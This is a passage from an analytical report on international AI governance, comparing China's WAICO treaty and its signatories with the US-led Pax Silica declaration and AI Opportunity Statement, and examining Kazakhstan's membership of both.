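| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
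| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

WAICO has the most support where China already has a regional organisation. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group that China helped to found, has ten members, and all of them signed except India. In South-East Asia, seven of the eleven members of the regional association ASEAN signed. A much smaller share of countries signed elsewhere: 13 of Africa's 54, five of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three of the Arab League's 22 members (Algeria, Oman and Sudan). No member of the European Union, NATO or the G7 signed.

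Most signatories are middle-income countries. Under the World Bank's July 2025 classification, only Russia, Oman and Brunei were high-income. Thirteen signatories were upper-middle-income, including China, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, and 16 were lower-middle-income, including Pakistan, Kenya and Vietnam. Of the roughly 25 countries the bank classed as low-income, only Mozambique, Sudan and Togo signed. Chinese officials present WAICO as a way to close the AI divide, but most of the countries with the least access to AI have not joined. Part of the reason may be that a body that trains officials and matches suppliers with buyers is more useful to countries that already have some data centres, engineers and online public services.

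SESEC cites an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's population and territory. Both shares are lower according to UN figures. The table uses the UN's population estimates for 2025 and excludes Antarctica from the world's land area.

| Group | Population | Share of world population | Area (million sq km) | Share of world area |
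|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 37 named signatories | 3.3 billion | 40% | 57 | 42% |
| The same without China | 1.9 billion | 23% | 48 | 35% |
| The 37 plus India | 4.8 billion | 58% | 61 | 45% |

The members have about two-fifths of the world's population and about two-fifths of its land. The unnamed thirty-eighth signatory cannot raise both shares to half, because India is the only remaining country with enough people and no remaining country has enough land. Both totals also depend heavily on a few large countries. China has 43% of the members' combined population, and Russia has 30% of their land.

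Each member would have one vote on the WAICO Council regardless of population, so Dominica, with about 66,000 people, would have the same vote as China. The number of states matters more than their population, and the 37 signatories are fewer than one in five of the world's states.

### How governments explained their decision

Ethiopia's Ministry of Innovation and Technology said that joining reflected the country's "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Cambodia's state news agency, Agence Kampuchea Presse, gave nearly the same reason in *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026), saying that membership reflects a "continued commitment to advancing digital transformation" and to wider cooperation on new technologies.

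Belarus was interested in common technical standards, while Pakistan's explanation was more political. Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026) reported that Pakistan's government promised to support AI cooperation across the Global South and backed efforts to bridge the global AI divide.

Brazil, the largest signatory in the Americas, has less clear reasons for signing. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) lists joint research, exchanges of technology and more equal access to AI, but these are WAICO's aims rather than Brazil's reasons for signing. Forum Macao promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries, so it has its own reasons to pair Brazil with China in a headline.

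Statements like these are weak evidence of why a state signed. The Ethiopian ministry also praised WAICO's aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and its development healthy and orderly, in nearly the same words China's Foreign Ministry used to summarise the agreement. Governments often explain a new membership by paraphrasing the treaty. None of the four named a project, loan or contract that it expected to receive.

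A government's choice of signatory is a small clue to why it signed. Ethiopia sent its technology minister, Cambodia its telecommunications minister and Kazakhstan its minister for AI. The ministers from Brunei and Togo had similar jobs. These five governments seem to have treated WAICO as a matter of digital development, and they sent the ministers whose departments will be asking for training and equipment. Laos and Pakistan sent their foreign ministers, for whom relations with Beijing would matter more.

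### A cheap signature with no political conditions

A cautious finance ministry would have had little reason to object to signing, because a government that has signed but not ratified the agreement owes WAICO no money. General treaty law requires only that a signatory not defeat the agreement's purpose, and that duty is hard to breach when the agreement is mostly about cooperation. Eleven of the 37 signatories were on the UN's list of least developed countries when they signed, and they would pay the least if the Council follows the postal union's scale closely.

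Refusing to sign could have been more awkward than signing. Many of these countries trade heavily with China or borrow from it, and SESEC likens WAICO to the Belt and Road programme. Signing is an easy way to please an important partner. China would hardly have needed to pressure anyone, and there is no public evidence that it did.

The agreement sets no political test for members, so its signatories have very different systems of government. Brazil and South Africa, which hold competitive elections, signed it, as did one-party states such as Laos and Cuba, and Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. A group limited to democracies would exclude many of these governments, and an American-led group would probably not admit Russia or Iran.

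The lack of conditions follows from China's idea of digital sovereignty. In a position paper released a week after the signing, Beijing said that countries have "the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology, as quoted by The Next Web. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that in practice this means deferring to state control of information. Governments that censor the internet can see that as a benefit, and nothing in the agreement requires other governments to start censoring.

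Salvemini thinks membership still comes with a condition, and writes that newcomers to the Chinese framework are asked for alignment rather than conversion. If so, the condition is informal, because the agreement does not call on members to support China at the UN or to buy Chinese equipment. A government that hopes for favours may still decide to do both.

### Training places and free models

China's most specific offer is the 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year. If WAICO's other 37 signatories shared them equally, each would get 27 a year. But Xi made the offer to developing countries in general, and there are about 130 of those, so the average would be fewer than eight a year. According to The Next Web, the 5,000 figure comes from Chinese state media and nobody has independently confirmed it.

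A few dozen trained officials could matter in a country the size of Lesotho, but would hardly matter in Indonesia. Salvemini, who is otherwise impressed by China's strategy, calls the commitments "crumbs" in budgetary terms. On this account, China makes them to show that it will bring AI to places the American technology industry does not reach.

The weather warning system, MAZU, is to go to 30 countries. China plans its cooperation centres with six regional groups: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, CELAC (Latin America and the Caribbean), the SCO, and BRICS (the group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa).

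None of these six groups has the same membership as WAICO. India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico all stayed out of WAICO, yet each belongs to at least one of the six. So unless China starts to favour WAICO members, a country does not have to join to benefit, though it may still expect founders to benefit first.

The same goes for China's AI models. The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, release open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. Alibaba's Qwen family passed three billion downloads in six months, and developers have built more than 300,000 other models on it, according to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face cited by The Next Web. That is about seven times the 418 million downloads of Google's Gemma in 2026 and 13 times the 227 million of Meta's Llama. Downloads are a poor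 measure of use because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Usage data point the same way. *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, from India's World, reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) on the marketplace OpenRouter in the last week of June 2026. This was 78% more than American models, which implies an American total of about 14 trillion. The figures show how popular Chinese models are with developers who compare prices and can switch easily. They do not show that Chinese models lead overall, because they cover only OpenRouter's traffic and many customers of the American companies buy from them directly.

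Price is the main reason. India's World cites industry executives, quoted by *Nikkei Asia*, who say that Chinese open-weight models can cut the cost of running an AI service by a factor of ten. In the CEIAS collection, Natixis economist Alicia García Herrero argues that cost and access matter more in much of the Global South than small gains in performance.

Governments can download free Chinese models without joining WAICO. A ministry in Nairobi could download Qwen before Kenya signed, and one in Abuja can download it now, although Nigeria has not signed. Free models therefore explain why governments want good relations with Chinese AI developers better than they explain why governments joined WAICO. Many countries lack the computing power, data and engineers to put a model to work. Membership will be worth having if the organisation's matching platform supplies these, but it will add very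 little if the platform only points members to models they can already download.

American policy may have helped China's case. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, and lifted the controls soon afterwards. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks episodes like this can make China look like the steadier partner. But China had been preparing the organisation for most of a year, and the restriction came only weeks before the Shanghai ceremony, so it is more likely to have reassured governments already leaning towards signing than to have first interested them in joining.

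Analysts disagree about how much adopting Chinese models makes a country dependent on China. Salvemini describes a quiet and lasting dependency, in which a ministry or bank builds its services on a downloaded model and whoever set the original standard influences what is later built around it. India's World makes a similar argument about developer communities and technical standards. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warns that access to any foreign technology "can be shut down overnight".

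Patil's warning applies much more to a model used by subscription than to a downloaded one. A government that holds a model's weights on its own machines can keep running the model whatever Beijing decides. The government would still need China for the next version, and perhaps for chips and maintenance, so its dependence would build up slowly.

### A founder's place in a field with few seats

Prestige is part of the appeal. Ethiopia and Cambodia both noted in their announcements that they are among the 29 founding members. That status has limited practical value, since all members have equal votes and the first states to ratify will make the early decisions. Still, smaller governments seldom help found an international institution, and their ministers can claim credit for it at home without giving anything up.

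Chinese officials have also made use of a real grievance, complaining that the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 neglected what developing countries wanted. Those summits grew out of the concerns of advanced economies, above all safety. SESEC describes WAICO as a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries. A government with no AI laboratories may reasonably care more about having any AI models at all than about the risks of the most powerful ones.

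This view is common outside WAICO too. Mongolia is not among the named signatories, but a former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, told a panel at the Shanghai conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries must first be able to adopt the technology. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, said the UN was trying to keep AI capabilities from remaining "concentrated in a small number of countries and regions".

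Exclusion from other forums is a good explanation for why Laos and Zambia joined, but a weaker one for Brazil and Serbia, which already had seats in the Global Partnership.

### The countries that stayed out

India, the most important absentee, sent a delegation to the conference led by a joint secretary, a senior civil servant, but did not sign. This made it the only founding BRICS country outside WAICO. India's World attributes the decision to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to poor relations between India and China. Salvemini adds that India wants to be a technological power in its own right and is wary of Chinese leadership. These are analysts' explanations, and neither source quotes an Indian official giving them.

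India has not joined WAICO, but some Indian start-ups develop a product on a leading American model and then move it to a Chinese one to save money. India's own AI effort has been slow. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, the government spent 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees it had set aside for AI, or 19%. If China carries out its plan to extend WAICO's work through BRICS and the SCO, India will have to deal with the organisation anyway, because India belongs to both groups.

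The other notable absentees do not appear to have explained publicly why they did not sign. Singapore was one of the seven founders of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, and joining a Chinese body seven months later might have strained its relations with the United States. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres and want American chips for them, which cannot be exported without a licence from the US government. Mexico sends most of its exports to the United States. These are good reasons for caution, but nobody outside the governments concerned can say whether they were decisive.

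The absence of Nigeria and Egypt is more puzzling, since both have close economic ties with China and Egypt belongs to BRICS. They may have doubts about the organisation, or they may just be slow. Any state can still join by accession, and waiting lets a state find out how much membership costs and whether the training materialises, so some of those missing from the list may join later.

Salvemini also lists the United States, the European Union and its member states, Britain, Japan and South Korea as absent. India's World does not expect any Western or strongly Western-aligned country to join. The European governments that joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 could hope for contracts and a say in a well-funded lender. WAICO, by contrast, has no published budget, and the richer countries do not need its training.

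### A Chinese sphere of influence, or a hedge?

Critics see the membership as an emerging bloc. Caster counts WAICO among the parallel institutions that China is building under its own leadership, and calls Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" for Europe because a European state has lent the project early legitimacy. In *China's Pivot on Global AI* (May 2026), Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues, in Salvemini's summary, that the Trump administration's AI plan seeks to counter Chinese influence in international bodies without offering an agenda of its own. Budget cuts have meanwhile weakened the State Department's work on cyber policy, and Washington has left groups such as the Freedom Online Coalition. Basu, quoted in India's World, expects Beijing to use the opening to win the Global South's support for its "state-centric governance vision of technology".

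Basu's analysis is good evidence of what China wants, but Basu wrote it two months before any state signed, so it cannot show why Kenya or Malaysia agreed. Caster also relies mainly on Chinese statements and strategy, and concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful".

Members may instead be hedging, which means keeping on good terms with both powers so as not to depend on either, or they may have joined for the services. Blablová leans towards services, and thinks WAICO appeals to members because it could supply them with AI capabilities. She expects China to gain a wider set of partners, openings for its companies and a "standing constituency for its UN positions". India's World expects most countries to deal selectively with both the American and Chinese sides, depending on cost, capability and security.

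The list of signatories is some evidence that WAICO is more than a Chinese sphere of influence, because several of them are hard to describe as Chinese clients. The Central Asian members are more or less China's friends, but Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei all have claims in the South China Sea that conflict with Beijing's, and Indonesia has repeatedly confronted Chinese vessels in waters off its Natuna Islands. Vietnam has long balanced carefully between the great powers, and its decision to have a chargé d'affaires sign two weeks after the main ceremony fits that habit. Kazakhstan has also joined an American-led group.

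The membership also does not give China control of larger bodies. The 38 members hold just under a fifth of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, which is short of a majority and too few to block a decision that needs two-thirds if every country votes. A group of that size is still useful for sponsoring resolutions and filling drafting committees, particularly if its members are used to working together in Shanghai.

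Even so, a government can join for the services and end up closer to China than it intended. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation describes China's approach as "selective shaping", in which it concentrates on technical standards, training and coalition-building, where it has advantages, and leaves the rest of AI governance alone. Chandola adds that China's openness mostly extends to spreading its own technology, since its domestic market remains subject to content controls and restrictions on moving data abroad.

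SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will develop real pluralism or adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. Much will depend on whether members can judge proposals for themselves. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have enough experts to question a draft standard or compare a Chinese offer with an American one. A small ministry whose staff trained in Shanghai and whose systems run on Qwen will find both harder, even if its government joined only to keep its options open.

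## Pax Silica and the American AI Opportunity Statement

By August 2026, Pax Silica, the United States' coalition on AI supply chains, had 25 signatories, and the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser American text, had 35. The Next Web listed these figures alongside WAICO's 38, but the three texts have different purposes. The American texts are statements of intent about supply chains, investment and exports, and neither sets safety requirements for AI systems.

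### What the declaration commits its signatories to

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, as posted by the Government of Lithuania, is about 500 words long. The signatories want to work together on parts of the supply chain ranging from energy and mineral refining through chips and data centres to software and the most advanced models. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to buy from suppliers "committed to fair market practices". They object to overcapacity and to dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. They also see a need to cooperate on enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology, and intend to tighten checks on foreign investment.

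The signatories use weak verbs throughout, such as "encourage", "believe", "seek" and "intend". Their firmest promise is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text sets no funding amounts or deadlines, does not list forbidden customers, and creates no secretariat, budget or voting procedure, so a government could sign it without taking any action.

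European governments wanted to be sure of the declaration's legal effect before they joined. The European Commission put questions to Washington and then told the governments that the declaration is "not legally binding" and does not affect the EU's freedom to regulate, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*.

The declaration never mentions China, although Asia Times calls China its clear target. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher version that mentions Donald Trump and warns about "countries or entities of concern". The copy that Lithuania's government posted has neither. If NE Global had an earlier draft, someone softened it before the signing, which would have helped South Korea and Singapore because both trade heavily with China.

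### From seven founders to 25 signatories

Seven states signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the summit and signed later, as did the EU, which attended as a guest along with Canada, Taiwan and the OECD.

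| Date | New signatories | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| Before the June summit | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | 14 |
| June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, European Union | 23 |

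The last row follows the list that a senior US official gave at the summit, which Kemelova reports in *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026). The four countries above it come from the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

Two names are missing from the table. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counted 25 signatories in August. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean's assessment for the think tank ORF America, gives a matching figure of 24 countries plus the EU. Italy is probably one of the missing two, since Start Magazine's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* reports that Italy confirmed its participation. Bean also counts Taiwan as part of the group, though it apparently has not signed.

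Pax Silica is a club, and in practice Washington chooses whom to invite. It publishes no conditions for entry, and its declaration has no procedure for joining. Singapore's digital ministry said that its official attended the first summit "at the invitation of the US", according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica declaration on AI*.

A state's usefulness to the supply chain and its relations with Washington seem to count for more in Pax Silica membership than its political system. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, welcomed Kazakhstan by praising its critical minerals, its economic modernisation and its place on a trade route across the Caspian Sea. Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* reported that when India joined at the AI summit in New Delhi, the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, spoke of technology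 "developed, deployed and controlled by free nations". But Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies without competitive national elections, had already signed.

Most states can join with one signature and no vote in parliament, but the EU needed several months. In March, France was ready to vote against letting the Commission negotiate, and Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that this held up the talks. France and some other members wanted to know who would steer the EU's part in the initiative, how it would fit with the G7, and whether the United States might use it to divide them. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The member states' representatives gave their approval on 3 June, and the Commission signed on 25 June.

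### The AI Opportunity Statement

The second text, officially titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), dates from the same June summit and has three priorities. The first is a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy AI. Under the second, signatories plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning the whole set of products from chips to applications. The third is private investment, including cross-border venture capital, new data centres and wider access to computing power.

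MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement's wording is milder, since signatories "support" policies that advance innovation and "aim to champion" a favourable environment but do not promise to repeal or avoid any particular law. A government with strict AI rules could sign and argue that its rules make people more willing to use the technology.

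Pax Silica members have access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, whereas those who sign only the AI Opportunity Statement have agreed symbolically on a common purpose, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, a South African news site. The statement has 35 signatories and Pax Silica has 25, so at least ten must have signed the statement alone. Bahrain appears to be one of them, because Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) names it as a signatory and it is not among the known members of Pax Silica. The State Department has drafted a letter warning all 35, including those who signed only the statement, against joining rival initiatives.

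### Why the head counts do not compare

| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement | Shanghai agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Declaration of intent | Declaration of intent | Treaty, binding on states that ratify once in force |
| Who can join | States the US invites | No procedure in the text | Any state, with the Council's approval |
| Main business | Supply chains, investment, protecting technology | Business-friendly rules, investment, exports | Training, sharing technology, coordinating rules |
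| Organs and dues | None in the declaration | None | Council, Secretariat, yearly contributions |
| Signatories | 25 | 35 | 38 |

The number of members matters in the WAICO Council, where votes are equal, but in a supply-chain group what each member makes matters much more. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands' signature in June mattered more to Pax Silica than those of a dozen countries with no part in the chip industry. The two American figures total 60, but they represent fewer than 60 states because many signed both texts.

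Neither American text contains the word "safety" or "risk". The closest language in the Pax Silica Declaration is a line calling "trustworthy systems" essential to the signatories' security and prosperity. Neither text gives governments a basis for common tests of dangerous models or a duty to report accidents.

### The American case for choosing partners

American officials start from the fact that AI depends on physical goods from a few places. China has a near-monopoly on several critical minerals and used it to retaliate in the tariff war that Trump began in 2025. Bean argues that an AI industry also needs chips, data centres, undersea cables, electricity and water, and that no country can secure all of these alone. Helberg made the same point to the *Financial Times* in November, saying that the technology for designing a chip, the machines for making it and the port it ships from may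 be in three different countries.

A group meant to reduce dependence on China can hardly admit China, and governments that share information about weak points in their supply chains have to trust the other members.

The second part of the case is about who supplies AI to the rest of the world. At the New Delhi summit in February, the American delegation promised allies advanced AI of their own and rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On this view, a country becomes sovereign in AI by owning and running good systems, which American companies are willing to sell. Bean warns that many countries might otherwise fall behind or choose less secure systems, and adds that the plan will work only if partners see clear benefits.

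Bean also defends the loose structure. A short common declaration, with a separate agreement for each partner, lets Washington ask Australia for minerals and Japan for chip-making equipment without negotiating one treaty that suits both. This structure has let the group add 18 signatories in about eight months, though they joined so quickly partly because they had to commit to so little.

### Objections, and how supporters answer them

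Bean lists the common complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that its membership is inconsistent because Canada and Mexico are outside. There was also early confusion about its purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the Indian press first presented it as a semiconductor group and others called it a "club" whose insiders could control the chip supply chain's chokepoints, while the State Department said all along that it was mainly about AI. Bean answers that it is still the best-placed small group for keeping the United States ahead in technology. That argument may persuade Congress, but it gives countries outside the group no reason to support it.

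Poorer countries have more reason to complain. In January, Kara (2026) pointed out in *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment 'Pax Silica'* that Europe and the emerging economies were outside the group. Europe is now well represented, but 18 of the 22 countries in the membership table are high-income under the World Bank's July 2025 classification. Only India and the Philippines are lower-middle-income, none is low-income and none is African. WAICO has almost the opposite mix of members.

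Supporters point to plans that would reach further. The State Department's cargo-checking project would begin in Panama and could extend to India, parts of Latin America and Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica. Bean would like the initiative's new training programme to serve the Global South as well. These are still only plans, and China's offer of training places is not much further along.

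Members also depend on American policy staying the same. HIIA's *Pax Silica*, from a Hungarian research institute, argues that Washington must prove its long-term credibility to attract capital and new members. At the December 2025 briefing where Helberg presented the initiative to foreign journalists, the State Department also defended letting Nvidia sell some AI chips to China, according to the Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. Helberg said that the AI race required both innovation and the spread of technology. A partner asked to give up cheap Chinese equipment might still wonder why American firms could keep selling to China. The brief American restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 would have raised the opposite worry, that Washington might restrict technology too much.

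HIIA also partly answers this by tracing a consistent American policy from the measures against Huawei in Trump's first term to Pax Silica, and Bean says both parties share the underlying aim. The aim may well last, but export rules can change within weeks, and a company planning a data centre needs to know whether its chips will arrive.

The EU tried to protect itself against this. Its participation does not affect its own export controls or its screening of foreign investment. The Commission also said it would ask Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without restrictions, which implies that signing the declaration does not guarantee supply.

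French critics called the pact "colonisation", according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. They feared that Europe would tie itself to American technology and export rules in return for a place in a US-led group. The case for joining was that Europe makes too few of the chips that matter and would have more influence over the rules as a member. The declaration requires little, so Europe has not lost much autonomy by signing it. The French objection would be stronger if the group adopted common export controls, which Reuters says the United States wants.

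Chinese officials and state media object to Pax Silica as a whole. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the members of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The State Department replies that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others". The group has blockaded nothing so far, and its members still trade with China. But it exists to move business away from Chinese suppliers, who would lose sales if it succeeded.

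### What Pax Silica has delivered

In August, Bean found few tangible results. On 26 March the State Department had announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It also hoped to attract private and state investors, and Bean names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates. Records examined for Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) did not show how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be small for an industry in which one advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion.

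The Panama project, known as Pax Pass or the Silicon Highway, would use software to compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, pick out risky shipments and speed up trusted ones. Bean thinks it could also help enforce export controls on chips. The State Department invited bids on 12 August for awards of up to $50 million each, and closed applications eight days later. The public listing showed total funding of zero, a discrepancy that Bureaucracy Times could not explain. By mid-November it had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the money or started work.

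Training has moved a little faster. At the June summit, Helberg launched the Foundry School, a programme developed with Stanford University to train engineers and entrepreneurs from member countries. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, announced plans for courses with Stanford at the same time.

There is no joint arrangement on exports, and each government still applies its own controls. The largest related purchase was agreed before Pax Silica existed. The EU is to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade agreement with the United States, which the two sides set out in a joint statement in August 2025. At least one company has prepared for stricter rules. G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi, announced a framework in February to show that it could meet Pax Silica's compliance demands.

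The main political result is a second text, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Its ten signatories, the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, were the first states to join Pax Silica. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common way to identify two kinds of asset that need protection, sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The first includes goods, software and know-how that would give a hostile state a military or economic advantage, and the second includes ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and security and resilience.

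This declaration goes further than the first. However, 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that it still has no common list of controlled goods and no binding limits on exports to China. The article, which draws on the *Financial Times*, says that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members thought the American rules were too broad. Ten days after the signing, *Science and Technology Daily* still listed the signatories as the United States and nine others.

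The largest physical project is a planned industrial hub in the Philippines, linked to an existing American-backed scheme for the island of Luzon. Bean sees it as a place to package chips, refine minerals and manufacture at lower cost, but wrote in August that the deals with private companies were not yet final. By November, tens of thousands of Filipinos had protested against the hub, which would cover the area of 3,000 football fields, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026).

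## Countries in both camps: Kazakhstan and the American demand to choose

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and the Shanghai agreement. It signed the American text in June 2026 and the Chinese one three weeks later. In August, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling partners that they could not belong to both groups. By early December there was no public sign that Washington had sent the letter, or that any state had left either group because of it.

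### Two signatures in three weeks

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and AI minister, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington on 25 June. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) quotes him as hoping for investment, technology transfer and access to partners' markets. He wants the country to process its own minerals, build data centres and export technology rather than only supply raw materials. The announcement says only that mineral processing "may be" a key area of cooperation and that membership "may also create" chances to finance projects.

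Washington was interested in Kazakhstan's minerals before Pax Silica existed. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) reports that Astana hosted talks on critical minerals that same June between the five Central Asian states and the US envoy, Sergio Gor.

Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement on 16 July, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke at the opening of the Shanghai AI conference the next day. According to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Tokayev stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph, sat next to Xi, opened in Mandarin and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence," Tokayev told the audience. He also offered to host WAICO's first meeting in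 Astana, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Kazakhstan did much more than it needed to do to avoid offending Beijing.

For decades Kazakhstan has followed what it calls a multi-vector foreign policy, which means keeping useful relations with Russia, China, the United States and the European Union without depending on any one of them. Geography also made it awkward to stay out of WAICO, because four of Kazakhstan's five neighbours (China, Russia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan) signed the agreement on the same day.

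### What Kazakhstan gets from each side

Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government hopes AI will become an export industry too. It relies mostly on American companies for the equipment. According to RUSI, both national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence for the first one. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia. They plan to build at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The planned investment is $10 billion, and Madiyev expects the site to run 100,000 chips, with 186 megawatts of capacity ready in 2027. Google Cloud has also agreed to run a node in Astana.

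In return, Kazakhstan offers mainly minerals and energy. It produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors that year, as The Times of Central Asia reports. Only Canada supplied more. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant makes nuclear fuel pellets and beryllium, tantalum and niobium products. Eurasian Resources Group, a mining company, plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in chips, and has a long-term contract with a Mitsubishi company in Japan. Fifteen tonnes is only about 2% of world output, but China makes almost all the rest, so buyers have few other sources.

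China's offer is less concrete. China borders Kazakhstan and is one of its leading trading partners. Through WAICO, China offers training, a platform to match buyers with suppliers, and cheap access to Chinese models. The models matter less to Kazakhstan than to many other signatories, because its two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are built on weights that the American company Meta published. Haidar adds that Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its best models, which would make the offer less attractive.

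WAICO gives Kazakhstan a vote, which Pax Silica does not. Once Kazakhstan ratifies the agreement, its vote on the Council will count as much as China's, whereas in Pax Silica the United States sets the agenda in practice. Kazakhstan's president says that no country should be only a consumer, so he has good reason to want that vote.

Kazakhstan therefore cannot easily substitute one relationship for the other. It could find training courses elsewhere, but it cannot buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips without American permission. It also borders China and would need Chinese goodwill for trade whatever it did about AI.

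### The draft letter

Michael Martina of Reuters reported the State Department's draft on 14 August, citing an internal document and a US official. The text, which TechCentral republished, is addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. It urges them to "choose deliberately" on AI and tells them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

The main demand is that countries signing the Pax Silica declaration may not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Signing is "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The demand does not mention China or WAICO by name. The official who spoke to Reuters was more direct, saying that the purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The official said it was difficult to see how a country could be a credible partner in one technology ecosystem while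 signing up to a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

The demand does not fit all 35 addressees, because at least ten had not signed the Pax Silica Declaration in August and so had no membership to lose. For them, the letter would set a condition for joining later.

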